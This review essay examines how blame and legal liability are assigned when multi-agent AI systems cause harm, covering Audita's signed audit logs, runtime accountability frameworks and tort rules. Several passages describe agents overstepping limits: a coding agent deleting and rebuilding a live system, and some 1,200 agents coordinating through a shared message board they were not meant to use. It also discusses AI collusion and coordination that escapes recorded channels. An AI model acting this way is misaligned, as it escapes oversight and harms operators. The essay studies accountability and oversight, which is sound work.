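A shared goal isn't enough to make a group one agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each earns 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may keep choosing 0. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 for each. The two agents would also both choose 1 if each assumed the other would adapt to its choice.

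Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not an agent in any meaningful sense if no member changes its way of responding when something else in the system changes. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts. A payment system in which all five agents follow fixed rules would therefore not be a collective agent, even though the company designed it as a unit. Its agents would keep paying invoices even if doing so began to harm the company.

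The answer could differ for agents that adapt to each other. Suppose the planner rewrites rejected drafts until a reviewer approves one. An overseer could make the reviewers stricter and see whether the planner compensates. If it does, a model of the group as one agent trying to get invoices paid might predict the group's behaviour well.

The researchers suggest using their framework to check for collusion between AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other, but they didn't test it on language-model agents. An overseer could learn from a positive result which goal the group appears to pursue. The result wouldn't establish that the group deserves blame, because a group can pass the test without being able to judge right and wrong.

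### Pipelines, markets and a shared message board

The payment system is a tightly organised pipeline with fixed roles and one rule for approving payments. Holding such a system responsible as a group is useful in the limited sense that the overseer should correct it as a unit, because the fault may lie in how its parts fit together. Ludwig's worry that blaming a group changes nothing has less force here, since the company can require two approvals without altering either reviewer. He could reply that responsibility then belongs to the people who chose the rule. This seems right for moral blame, because the pipeline cannot judge whether its own rules are acceptable and so fails List's conditions for being held responsible, even if it meets his conditions for being an agent.

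Agents that meet in a market usually have different owners and no common way to make decisions. Suppose 20 shopping agents each fail to pay a seller 1,000. This resembles the armoured car case, so each agent's owner should answer for 1,000. If the agents instead crash the seller's website by all sending requests at once, no agent causes a separate part of the harm. On Ludwig's account, each participant that should have foreseen the crash would be responsible for all of it. If none could have foreseen it, the crash is more like List's stampede.

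Friedenberg and Halpern's measure is also useful in a market because it draws attention to how hard it is for the agents to coordinate. If the agents had no way to communicate, their group blame is low, but the seller could add a queue to prevent another crash. But an overseer shouldn't assume that a market can never be a collective agent, since Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets among the groups that people might intuitively regard as one.

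Some groups fall between these two types. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) discusses about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately during tests run by OpenAI but began using a shared message board. They developed conventions, took on different roles and made commitments to each other. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." Some of these arrangements persisted as individual agents came and went.

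Grinbaum considers the group more than a collection of individuals but less than a corporate agent. Its membership kept changing, and it had no unified way to make decisions and no mechanism for holding it responsible. A prominent coordinator assigned many tasks but was not the main coordinator of the agents' most serious joint action, so blaming the visible leader could have been a mistake. Ludwig's approach seems to fit this case better than List's, provided the overseer also deals with the message board. Otherwise, new agents could pick up the same conventions.

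### Whether blaming the group shelters its members

Blaming a group might let its members escape responsibility. In reply, List argues that the group's responsibility is additional to theirs. Individuals are still responsible for what they knowingly and willingly did in carrying out the group's decisions, authorising them or designing the organisation. For an AI system, people at the company usually do the authorising and designing.

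This answer works only if somebody reviews the individuals. A company could announce that "the payment system" had failed, replace all five agents and never ask why A skipped its check or who decided that one approval was enough. The new reviewer might then skip the same check. To prevent this, the overseer can make separate findings about the system and about each agent. For example, the company could require two approvals because the old rule was unsafe, and also withdraw A's power to approve payments until it reliably checks bank details.

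List also suggests that organisations in high-stakes fields should need a licence, granted only if their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. Under such a rule, the ferry company would have had to show that it had such procedures before carrying passengers.

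## Separating fault from causation with declared duties and signed records

To make separate findings about the five payment agents, the overseer needs to know which of them contributed to the loss and which broke a duty. Judging by causation alone could lead the overseer to blame the sender, which was decisive but not at fault, and to overlook reviewer A, which was at fault even though it wasn't decisive. The silent monitor was the only agent that was both decisive and at fault.

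*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that reports causation and fault separately. The company registers each agent's duties in advance, and the agents sign their messages as they work. After a loss, the system uses this record to produce a verdict on each agent, covering the four parts of a negligence claim: which duties applied, whether the agent breached them, whether it helped cause the outcome, and how much harm followed.

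### Records that reveal tampering

Developers usually keep logs for debugging, and these logs don't prove who wrote an entry or whether any entries are missing. In Audita, every message between agents identifies its author, cites the earlier messages it acts on, and states the effect its author commits to bring about. It also carries a digital signature that only the author's secret key can produce. The sender's transfer order, for example, would cite the approvals it relied on. The system rejects commands without citations, and recipients sign for the messages they get.

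Audita seals the record at regular intervals. It computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each message, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one hash remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, makes later tampering visible, because changing any message would change the final hash. Each seal also includes the previous one. If the company, its software suppliers and its insurer all hold copies of the seals, none of them can rewrite the history alone. Each message needs little storage, 393 bytes in Du and Chen's tests.

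*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, similarly calls for a signature on every tool action and a Merkle tree to protect the signed entries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tamper-evidence in its principle of auditability. It makes the operator of the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records coherent across agents and organisations.

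A seal shows that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the record was complete. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. Programs outside the agents' control would record every model call, tool call, message, memory change and delegation, and number the entries on each channel, so that a missing number would reveal a missing entry. This can't reveal anything about a channel that nobody records. If A had told B in an unrecorded shared document that the invoice looked fine, the numbering would have no gap. HANSARD is also only a design so far, and its overhead at full scale is unknown.

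### From signed messages to a verdict

Audita starts its analysis when a declared condition becomes true, such as money going to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. It follows the citations back from the transfer and collects every message that led to it. It also adds an entry for each required action that an agent failed to take, so the analysis includes the monitor's failure to halt the payment even if the monitor logged nothing. It leaves out other programs that didn't halt the payment, because no registered duty required them to.

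Next, a check called the production gate removes commands whose effects never reached the outcome. If the sender's order cites both approvals, both pass. If it cites only B's, because one approval is enough, A's approval has no path to the payment and the gate removes it. The text of A's and B's messages would be the same in both cases, so an overseer who read only that text could not distinguish the two cases. The drawback is that A's result depends on how accurately the sender cites its reasons.

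Audita then grades the remaining messages and omissions by degree of responsibility, using Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause. Sardianos and colleagues argue that the usual formula doesn't fit this definition because it counts changes to other variables, which the definition doesn't allow. Du and Chen instead divide 1 by the total number of actions in the joint cause and facts held fixed. The two approvals form a two-member joint cause, so each reviewer still gets 1/2. An agent can't lower its degree of responsibility by splitting one command into several messages.

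Sardianos and colleagues would add a measure of how far the harm came from the combination of agents:

combination measure = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing all agents

The measure is 1 for the two reviewers alone, because removing both prevents the loss while removing either one changes nothing. For all five agents it is −1, because removing only the planner or only the sender prevents the loss, which makes the individual effects sum to 2. A value this low would normally mean that individual agents could have prevented the harm, so it hides the fact that removing either reviewer alone would have changed nothing. Sardianos and colleagues say that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in systems where only some agents are redundant.

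Audita then tests each supposed cause by counterfactual replay, and reports the cause only if removing it lowers the risk of the outcome by a set margin. To test an omission, it inserts the action that the agent's registered policy would have produced from the same information, which for the monitor would be a halt.

If the sender cited both approvals, the verdict on the payment would look like this, with a harm of 100,000 throughout:

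| Agent | Duty | Breach? | Degree of responsibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Draft payments as instructed | No | 1 | Involved, not culpable |
| Reviewer A | Check the bank details | Yes | 1/2 | Culpable |
| Reviewer B | Do its own, different check | No | 1/2 | Involved, not culpable |
| Sender | Send approved payments | No | 1 | Involved, not culpable |
| Monitor | Halt payments that meet its rule | Yes | 1 | Culpable |

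If the sender cited only B's approval, A's degree would fall to 0 and B's would rise to 1. Audita would still report A's breach but clear A of causing the loss. Methods that name a single culprit cannot express this result.

A's owner could contest the word "culpable" even when the sender cited both approvals, because B's approval was enough for the payment. Du and Chen describe the causation part of the verdict as whether the violation made a difference, and by that description A should not be culpable. But their formal rule requires only a breach and a degree above 0, and A has both. The overseer can avoid this dispute by reporting A's breach and its degree separately instead of combining them into one word.

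The breach finding also solves part of the dilution problem. Adding careless copies of A lowers each reviewer's degree of responsibility, but A and all its copies still have a breach on their records.

### What a record can prove

Du and Chen prove several guarantees under three assumptions: the overseer can rerun the system exactly, agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. They also require that a program can test each duty using only the agent's own messages, the actions it failed to take and the information it received. "Compare the bank details with the supplier register before approving" qualifies as a duty, but "never approve a forged invoice" doesn't, because the record doesn't show which invoices are forged.

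Under these conditions, Audita never finds an agent culpable if it fulfilled its duties, because other agents can make it causally involved in a harm but can't make it breach a duty. In 600 simulated incidents of this kind, the compliant agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 while its culpability stayed at 0. Audita also produced a certificate naming the agent that had caused the involvement. As Du and Chen acknowledge, the guarantee against false findings follows largely from how they define the verdict, so it is more a reason to adopt their definition than a discovery about agents.

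A second guarantee concerns missing evidence. If someone deletes B's approval from a sealed record, the seal shows that an entry by B is missing, but the overseer can no longer rule out that A's approval was the only one. Audita therefore reports A's degree as a range from 1/2 to 1. Deleting evidence of A's own breach would not clear A, because Audita would report whose evidence was missing.

Du and Chen tested this protection with forged and deleted entries. Forgeries had no effect on the verdict when the record was signed, but in an unsigned copy of the same messages they led to findings against an innocent agent in all 450 trials. Deletions widened the ranges, but the true degree was always inside them.

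The proofs also limit what any auditor can determine from the record alone. Suppose A had compared the bank details with the register, as its duty required, but the register itself contained the forger's details. A would have complied and still approved a forged invoice. The auditor must either find A at fault for doing what the company asked or miss an approval that was wrong and helped to cause the loss.

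Du and Chen prove that no rule of the permitted kind can avoid both errors if compliant agents sometimes make mistakes. In tasks like their maths problems, a rule that avoided both would have to work out the right answer itself. For payments, it would have to recognise every forgery, and a company could then use it to review the invoices instead. The overseer must therefore choose which error to accept. Audita accepts the second, so it doesn't blame an agent for an honest mistake.

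### Tests on maths problems and simulated accidents

In the first experiment, teams of language-model agents solved school-level maths problems from GSM8K, a public collection. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The aggregator had a declared duty to combine the answers by a set rule, and each solver had a duty to give the answer its own working led to. Du and Chen generated three sets of 480 cases and introduced faults that resembled those seen in earlier studies of agent failures.

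A solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 138 of the 145 adverse incidents (95%), although Du and Chen had expected few joint failures. They report a range of 95–98% across the three sets, but their count for one set, 43 of 47, is 91%.

The result depends partly on the duties the researchers chose. The aggregator counts as a cause because following its rule would have prevented the wrong answer. Without that duty, only a solver would presumably have been to blame in many of the same incidents. Data from outside the experiment gives the result some support. In 58.7% of the Who&When runs, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate stayed silent through the decisive error, and the experts blamed another agent.

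To compare methods, Du and Chen added up the differences between the degrees each method reported and the correct ones:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Removing one action at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

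The duties account for Audita's advantage. Without them, its error is almost twice that of the Shapley value. Giving this version access to the right answers didn't help, because it treats honest mistakes as breaches and the ground truth doesn't.

The second experiment used CulpaBench, a collection of simulated incidents in which robots, planners and supervisors share a factory. Each type of incident tests a different problem, such as two sufficient commands, a command that came too late or a missing halt. Audita reproduced the correct degrees exactly in all of them, and also in 579 harmful incidents that combined these problems at random. In those 579 incidents, removing one action at a time had an average error of 0.370.

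In 300 accidents that no agent caused, language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita named nobody. An overseer who relied on such a judge would retrain or remove an agent after every accident, including those that no change to the agents could have prevented.

Judges also had trouble with omissions. In 74 incidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because a supervisor had not issued the halt required before the worker entered. Every command the agents issued complied with their duties. Judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed the silent supervisor as a candidate. An overseer who wants a language model to consider the payment system's monitor should therefore give the model a list of all the agents and their duties as well as the log.

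### How far to trust the results

Audita's error of zero on CulpaBench is good evidence that Du and Chen implemented their definitions properly, because the program that calculated the correct answers shares no code with Audita's analysis. But both programs use the same definitions of degree and breach, so the test can't show that these are the right ones. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study with human participants in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

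The shared definitions also affect the comparison with language-model judges. A judge that must name one agent can't match an answer that includes two, however well it reasons, so part of its 0.589 error comes from the answer format. A fairer comparison would give the judge the list of duties and let it name several agents or none.

The judges were also weak by current standards. Du and Chen used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and two smaller models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the Who&When logs, Qwen2.5-72B named the right agent in 41.3% of runs after reading the whole log, while the newer GLM-5.2 reached 62.5% in the tests of DeFA. Stronger judges might also be more willing to say that nobody was responsible, but we can't tell from these experiments. With the smallest model, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita on the maths problems (0.041 against 0.111).

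CulpaBench is only loosely based on real accidents. Du and Chen based its incident types on 42 public records of robot accidents, but only one of those accidents involved a chain of delegation, and none involved overdetermination (two sufficient causes). They included overdetermination because lawyers and philosophers consider it important. The payment case suggests it could matter more for software agents, since companies often add a second reviewer as a backup.

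Most companies would find replay the hardest assumption to meet. Exact replay requires fixed versions of every model and tool, and the replays must run one at a time, because running them together changes how the hardware rounds numbers. A company that rents its models from a supplier has to estimate the effect from repeated runs instead. By Du and Chen's formula, with 100 replays of each version and a 5% chance of a false report, the observed fall in risk must exceed the required margin by about 30 percentage points. Sardianos and colleagues say the largest gap in their design is the question of when replay is valid. They would make no claim of causation when replay is unreliable.

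Audita loses its advantage when it can't replay a run. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a simplified version named the right agent in 40.8% of runs, slightly less often than ordinary judges using the same model.

Complete records may be just as rare. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that an auditor may have neither logs nor the agents' identities, because the text often leaves the system that produced it. Du and Chen tested a milder version of this problem by moving 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel. Audita then missed 15.7% of the responsibility, but it never assigned blame wrongly in 1,200 trials. A finding that an agent was not involved is therefore less secure than a finding that it was.

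Large incidents are also hard to analyze, because each additional action that might be a cause roughly doubles the calculation time. Audita took 0.9 seconds for eight such actions and 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 24 would take most of a day.

### Acting while the agents are still running

Audita covers events that happen at a definite moment, but not harm that builds up gradually, like the string of refusals that kept students from meeting their supervisor. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes the Adaptive Accountability Framework, which looks for such harmful patterns while the system is running, estimates which agents are responsible and changes those agents' incentives or behaviour.

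Designers first declare norms, such as a limit on inequality between agents or on how much of a resource one agent may take. The framework then keeps a running total of how far a measured value exceeds its normal level:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + measured value − normal value − allowance)

The framework raises an alarm when the total of the deviations passes a threshold, so a single small deviation has little effect but repeated ones add up. It also maintains a graph of influences between events. When a new event enters the record, the framework tests whether recent events help to predict it, and links those that do. A one-step path from an agent's action to an event has a weight of 0.8, and each further step multiplies the weight by 0.8, so direct influences count more than distant ones. An agent's score for an event is its share of the total weight. After an alarm, the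 framework adds up each agent's scores for recent events to choose which agents to correct.

These scores are responsibility shares, which measure influence without regard to duty. Suppose the graph for the payment case runs from the draft to each approval, from each approval to the transfer, and from the transfer to the loss. The planner's share would be 0.33, because two paths start from its draft. The sender's would be 0.26 and each reviewer's 0.21. The monitor's would be zero, because it took no action that could start a path. The framework would therefore correct the planner first, even though the planner did nothing wrong.

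The framework does better when the harmful actions themselves break the norm, as in Alqithami's experiments. These simulated agents that either shared a limited resource or contributed to a common fund. They tested nine methods under 324 combinations of settings, including the number of agents, the size of penalties and the proportion of rogue agents. With ten random seeds and three repetitions of each, there were 87,480 runs in total.

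The framework reduced violations in 96% of the combinations compared with agents that learned by a standard method without oversight. The median reduction was a modest 11.9%, and the total reward hardly changed. When 10% of the agents were rogue, the agent ranked as most responsible was the right kind of target in 97% of the cases in which the framework produced a score.

Alqithami also tested parts of the framework separately. These are the violation rates in the resource-sharing task without rogue agents, where 0 means no violations:

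| Method | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Full framework | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Framework without attribution | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Penalties only | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.708 |
| Direct changes to responsible agents' behaviour only | 0.411 | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| Fixed limit on every agent's actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalties made no useful difference in the experiment. Nearly all the improvement came from directly changing the behaviour of the agents that the framework held responsible, and that improvement disappeared without attribution. The results therefore support correcting agents more than punishing them. Alqithami nevertheless concludes that local penalties are enough, partly because of a theorem that limits long-run violations when penalties exceed what rogue agents can gain.

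A fixed limit did better than either. It blocked every forbidden action, and the agents' total reward was higher. If a company can state a norm as a limit on individual actions, it should usually enforce that limit directly. The company in the payment case could block any transfer to an account that isn't in its supplier register. Attribution is more useful for harmful patterns that no limit on a single action would prevent, but the experiments provide little evidence about those.

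The advantage also shrinks as the population grows. With 500 agents, the framework reduced violations by only 1.5% without rogue agents and 4.1% with them. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025), an earlier version, reported much less inequality between agents. In the later experiments, the effect on inequality was mixed, and inequality rose slightly in the resource-sharing task with 50 agents. The simulations used unsigned logs, so they don't test whether the framework would still work if someone tampered with the records.

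The framework's slow detection limits its use for payments. The median delay between the start of an attack and the alarm was 71 steps, too late to stop a single transfer. The framework might detect that A has approved hundreds of invoices unusually quickly, if someone had declared a norm for review times. Audita would be better for explaining a particular loss afterwards.

### Who writes the duties

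Both systems depend on rules that somebody has to write. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must state the standard it applies. Otherwise, two overseers could agree on everything that happened and publish opposite findings without anyone seeing why.

The duties can also be incomplete. If A only had to check the arithmetic and the monitor only had to halt unapproved payments, Audita would find no agent culpable. It would list as involved the planner, the sender and any reviewer whose approval the sender cited, but not the monitor, which had no duty to halt this payment. That report would be accurate, and it would give the overseer reason to check the list of duties. But a company protecting its reputation could present it as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

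Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, and who should write these rules may depend on the setting. Inside one organisation, the organisation can write them alone. It can also name an accountable system owner or approval authority in advance, instead of searching for one decisive agent afterwards. This is simple, but the organisation then judges its agents by its own rules. It could at least seal the duties before the agents start work, as HANSARD would do with a system's logging commitments, so that nobody can quietly rewrite them after a loss.

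When several organisations' agents work together, the duties have to come from an agreement, which the participants may negotiate or a platform may set as a condition of taking part. Reid and colleagues compare this with international flights, which depend on rules shared by different countries' regulators. A platform can settle the terms faster, but it can write duties that leave other companies' agents in breach whenever something fails.

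Even an agreed duty may mean different things to different agents. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can use the same field names and status labels in different senses. If the auditing firm's reviewer marks an invoice "verified" after checking the arithmetic, and the bank's monitor takes this to mean someone has checked the account, each may comply with its own version of the rule. The agreement therefore needs to define what an agent must do before using the label.

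Agents on the open internet may have no common rules. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility may then have no single end. The overseer can still investigate which agents contributed to a loss if enough of the record survives. But it has to choose whose rules to apply before it can say that one of them was at fault, and the owner of the accused agent may never have accepted those rules.

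## Which people and companies answer for the agents

Reviewer A and the monitor cannot repay any of the 100,000, even if everyone accepts that they were at fault, because only people and organisations can be liable. The overseer's findings about agents must therefore lead to findings about people and companies: the developers who built the agents, the deployers who put them to work, the operators who run them and the users who give them tasks.

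Suppose again that an outside auditing firm runs reviewer A, a bank runs the monitor, and the company runs the other three agents. Under the simplest rule, each organization answers for the agents it runs. But the auditing firm may have bought A from a developer whose model tends to skip checks, or the company may have sent A invoices in a format A couldn't read.

### A mapping from components to parties

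Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a formal mapping. It starts with a list, drawn up before anything goes wrong, of the models, skills and tools that each party developed, deployed or maintains. After a harm, the overseer estimates how much each party contributed to it:

causal contribution = (probability of the harm, given what happened) − (probability of the harm without that party's relevant decisions)

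The overseer then asks whether a reasonably informed party in the same role should have foreseen the harm, so a developer can't avoid responsibility by not testing its product. A party's responsibility is proportional to its causal contribution if it should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. All the shares add up to 1, and the rest goes to an "institutional layer" that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation, but didn't.

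This is the but-for test applied to owners instead of agents. In the payment case, the company and the bank each have a causal contribution of 1 and the auditing firm has 0, so the firm bears no responsibility for A's skipped check. If the firm had also run reviewer B, its contribution would be 1. The result therefore depends on who happens to own which agents.

The formulas also don't determine the institutional share. If the company and the bank both should have foreseen the loss, they could bear 0.5 each, or 0.3 each with 0.4 left for institutions. Both results satisfy every condition. If no institution had the authority to prevent the loss, nobody bears the remainder.

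Hu and colleagues would also score each party on several dimensions, such as law, professional standards and ethics, and combine the scores using weights that the parties record in advance. They expect disputes about the weights, but argue that recording them at least makes the value choices visible. That is better than hiding the choices, though a large platform could still impose its weights on all its users. They also address the objection that so much record keeping would favour rich companies and slow down useful systems, answering that lack of trust holds back adoption more than cost does.

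Hu and colleagues take their worked example from WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites. A monitoring program that had learned to recognise patterns that often precede failure gave a risk score of 0.51 to poorly matched search queries and 0.43 to detours through an outside search engine. The researchers trace the first pattern to the developer of the search skill, who hadn't specified its limits, and the second to the platform operator, who hadn't restricted navigation. The user bears almost no responsibility unless someone had disclosed the risk or the user had authorised the action.

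The example shows what a mapping would look like but provides little evidence that this one is right. A risk score predicts failure, but it doesn't establish that the skill developer's decision caused it. Showing causation would require a replay with a properly limited skill.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* instead assigns responsibility for a result to whoever accepts an output and acts on it. An agent may reject a language model's advice or a tool's answer, so the agent's owner is ultimately responsible, not the upstream providers. Under this rule, the company would answer for the forged payment because its sender accepted the approvals. The rule is easy to apply and gives owners a reason to check what they receive. But the company paid the auditing firm so that it wouldn't have to check the bank details itself.

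Whoever decides which person or company answers for an agent may have an interest in the outcome. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a 13-hour outage in December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of fixing a defect. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes had never covered AI agents. Medsker and Virmani argue that the engineer took the blame for a sequence of actions nobody had time to interrupt.

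### When people blame the machine

Jurors may blame an AI system even though the law doesn't allow them to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in accidents involving generative AI. Each participant read two of four scenarios and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% of participants assigned the system some fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

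One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The second time, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the deployer's fell to 30%. On a loss of 100,000, with compensation reduced by the victim's share, the victim would receive 75,000. If the deployer had taken on the system's 15%, the victim would have received 90,000.

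In 73% of the 97 cases in which participants had blamed the system, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. This figure assumes that the deployer should take all of the system's blame. If the three parties' original shares are instead scaled up to total 100%, the proportion of cases with extra blame for the victim or the user falls to 27%. Participants answered an online survey individually, and real jurors might correct each other when they deliberate.

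A court could prevent the shift by adding the agent's share to its deployer's, as American law does for employees and employers. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the 60% threshold that made the employer liable for all the damages.

Courts have held companies liable for what a single AI system said. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity." A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the customer C$812. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), a German court ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for its AI search summaries, which the court treated as an expression of Google's own business. Both cases involved one company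 and one answer, and Medsker and Virmani doubt that the Canadian ruling can serve as a model for failures spread across many systems.

The employment analogy is weaker when an agent departs from its task, because an employer may not be liable for what an employee does for their own purposes outside the job. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would use the log of the user's interaction with the agent to find where the agent departed from the authorised task. If an agent acts only as a tool, ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If it plans together with the user, the closest rules are those for independent contractors and professional advice. If it departs from the task on its own, Yao combines the rule about straying employees with strict product liability, under which a victim need not prove the manufacturer's negligence, so the developer may have to pay when the user doesn't.

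### When one wrongdoer can't pay

Suppose a court finds the auditing firm 60% at fault for the loss of 100,000, the bank 30%, and a supplier that set up the approval software 10%. The auditing firm is insolvent and can pay nothing. These percentages depend on the court accepting A's approval as a cause, perhaps under the NESS test, even though B's approval would have released the payment anyway.

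Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the whole 100,000 from either the bank or the supplier. Whichever pays can then claim "contribution", which means recovering from the other wrongdoers what it paid beyond its own share. Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share, so the company receives 30,000 from the bank and 10,000 from the supplier, and bears the auditing firm's 60,000 itself.

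The solvent parties still have to divide the missing share under the first rule. American courts and statutes usually do this in proportion to fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a court rejected an equal split and turned two solvent parties' shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80%. In the payment case, the bank would bear three times as much as the supplier:

| Rule | Company recovers | Bank finally pays | Supplier finally pays |
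|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, missing share divided by fault | 100,000 | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided equally | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Joint and several only for parties at 51% or more | 40,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Several only | 40,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

The third rule is a compromise that some American states have adopted. It doesn't help the company here, because only the insolvent party is above the threshold.

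Joint and several liability gives the bank a reason to ask whether its partners are careful and insured before connecting its agent to theirs. Under this rule, the company also doesn't have to prove each defendant's percentage of fault, which matters only when the defendants divide the loss among themselves. It still has to show that each party it sues was at fault and contributed to the loss. However, a party with little fault and a lot of money may pay nearly everything. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant at 1% fault may have to pay 99,000. Large companies might therefore refuse to let their agents deal with those of small firms.

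Several-only liability avoids that unfairness to the bank, but it gives owners a reason to put their riskiest agents in thinly capitalised subsidiaries, because victims would bear any share a subsidiary couldn't pay. The company would also have to contest every percentage point, since each is worth 1,000.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability as a narrow exception for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Telling mock jurors about such rules rarely moved their findings of fault across a threshold that would change who paid, so the researchers don't expect jurors to adjust their findings to avoid that result. The exception would protect victims when a liable party is insolvent, but it wouldn't restore what victims lose when jurors shift the machine's blame onto them.

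The victim's own fault can also reduce what it recovers. Suppose the court assigns the last 10% of the fault to the company, for requiring only one approval, instead of to the supplier. Under comparative fault, the company's claim falls to 90,000. It could collect all of that from the bank under joint and several liability, but only 30,000 under several-only liability. Some courts also make a victim who was at fault share the insolvent party's portion, as in *Ambriz v. Kress*. Under that approach, the bank would pay 75,000 and the company would bear 25,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, the company would recover nothing.

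Comparative fault gives victims an incentive to take precautions, such as requiring two approvals. Contributory negligence gives victims a stronger incentive but everyone else a weaker one, because a careless bank escapes liability whenever it can find a small mistake by the company.

### When nobody knows who did it

The rules so far depend on the company being able to show who contributed. Courts have relaxed this requirement in two Californian cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third man, who was hit in the eye and couldn't prove whose gun the shot came from. The court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he hadn't caused the injury, a rule known as alternative liability.

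The rule would suit a payment system that releases money at the first approval but doesn't log which approval came first. If two firms' reviewers both skipped the check on the bank details, the company could sue both firms, and each would have to show that its own reviewer came second. This gives owners a reason to keep records that could clear them. The rule wouldn't help against reviewer B, which did its check properly, because it applies when every defendant was negligent, as both hunters in *Summers* were. It also doesn't fit easily when any one of 50 agents might have caused the loss, since most of those held liable would have caused nothing.

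*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved a larger group of possible defendants. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed illnesses years later and could no longer identify the manufacturer. The court allowed a claim against companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it couldn't have made the dose in question.

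Suppose unidentified shopping agents crash a seller's website, costing it 100,000, and three providers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of such agents. Under market-share liability, the providers would pay 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000, and the seller would not have to prove whose agents sent the requests. But in the DES cases, every manufacturer made much the same drug, while one provider's agents may send ten times as many requests as another's. A provider that limited its agents would pay as much as one with the same market share that didn't, unless it could prove that its agents had stayed away. The rule is easier to defend when several companies sell unmodified copies of the same open model.

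### Records of what passed between agents

Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that most law on AI agents assumes a single agent with a known developer and a person who authorised it to act. But a coordinating agent may choose specialist agents from other companies while it works. If Company X's agent passes a task to Company Y's agent, which then calls on Company Z's, no person has chosen that combination.

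Three areas of law are then hard to apply. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance. An employer's liability depends on identifying who authorised the action. Rules for joint wrongdoers could apply in theory, but Srinivasan thinks they are unworkable unless there is a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff. Without one, the victim can't establish which agent caused the harm, and the court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

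Suppose reviewer A had approved the invoice but noted that it couldn't read the bank details, and the company's software had dropped the note before the approval reached the sender. The auditing firm would look careless to anyone who read only the sender's log. A record of the handoff would show that the company lost the warning, and most of the fault could then shift from the firm to the company.

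The argument is strongest under several-only liability, where the victim's compensation depends on each defendant's exact share. Under joint and several liability, the company needs to prove only that the bank was at fault and contributed to the harm, and the bank's log may be enough to prove both. Alternative liability shifts some of the remaining burden to the defendants. So missing records don't always defeat a victim's claim, but they make the outcome depend heavily on which rule the court applies.

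Srinivasan makes three proposals. Regulators should require a log at every handoff that records which agent acted, who built it, what it received and what it produced. Every agent should have a verifiable identity linked to its developer. Legislators should specify how to divide liability when agents from different companies combine without human authorisation. They could choose joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless that developer proves otherwise.

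Handoff logs would contain confidential business data, and a company could falsify its own entries unless the records were signed. Using an agent's identity to trace it to its developer may also identify the wrong party, for example if the auditing firm had rewritten agent A's instructions after buying it.

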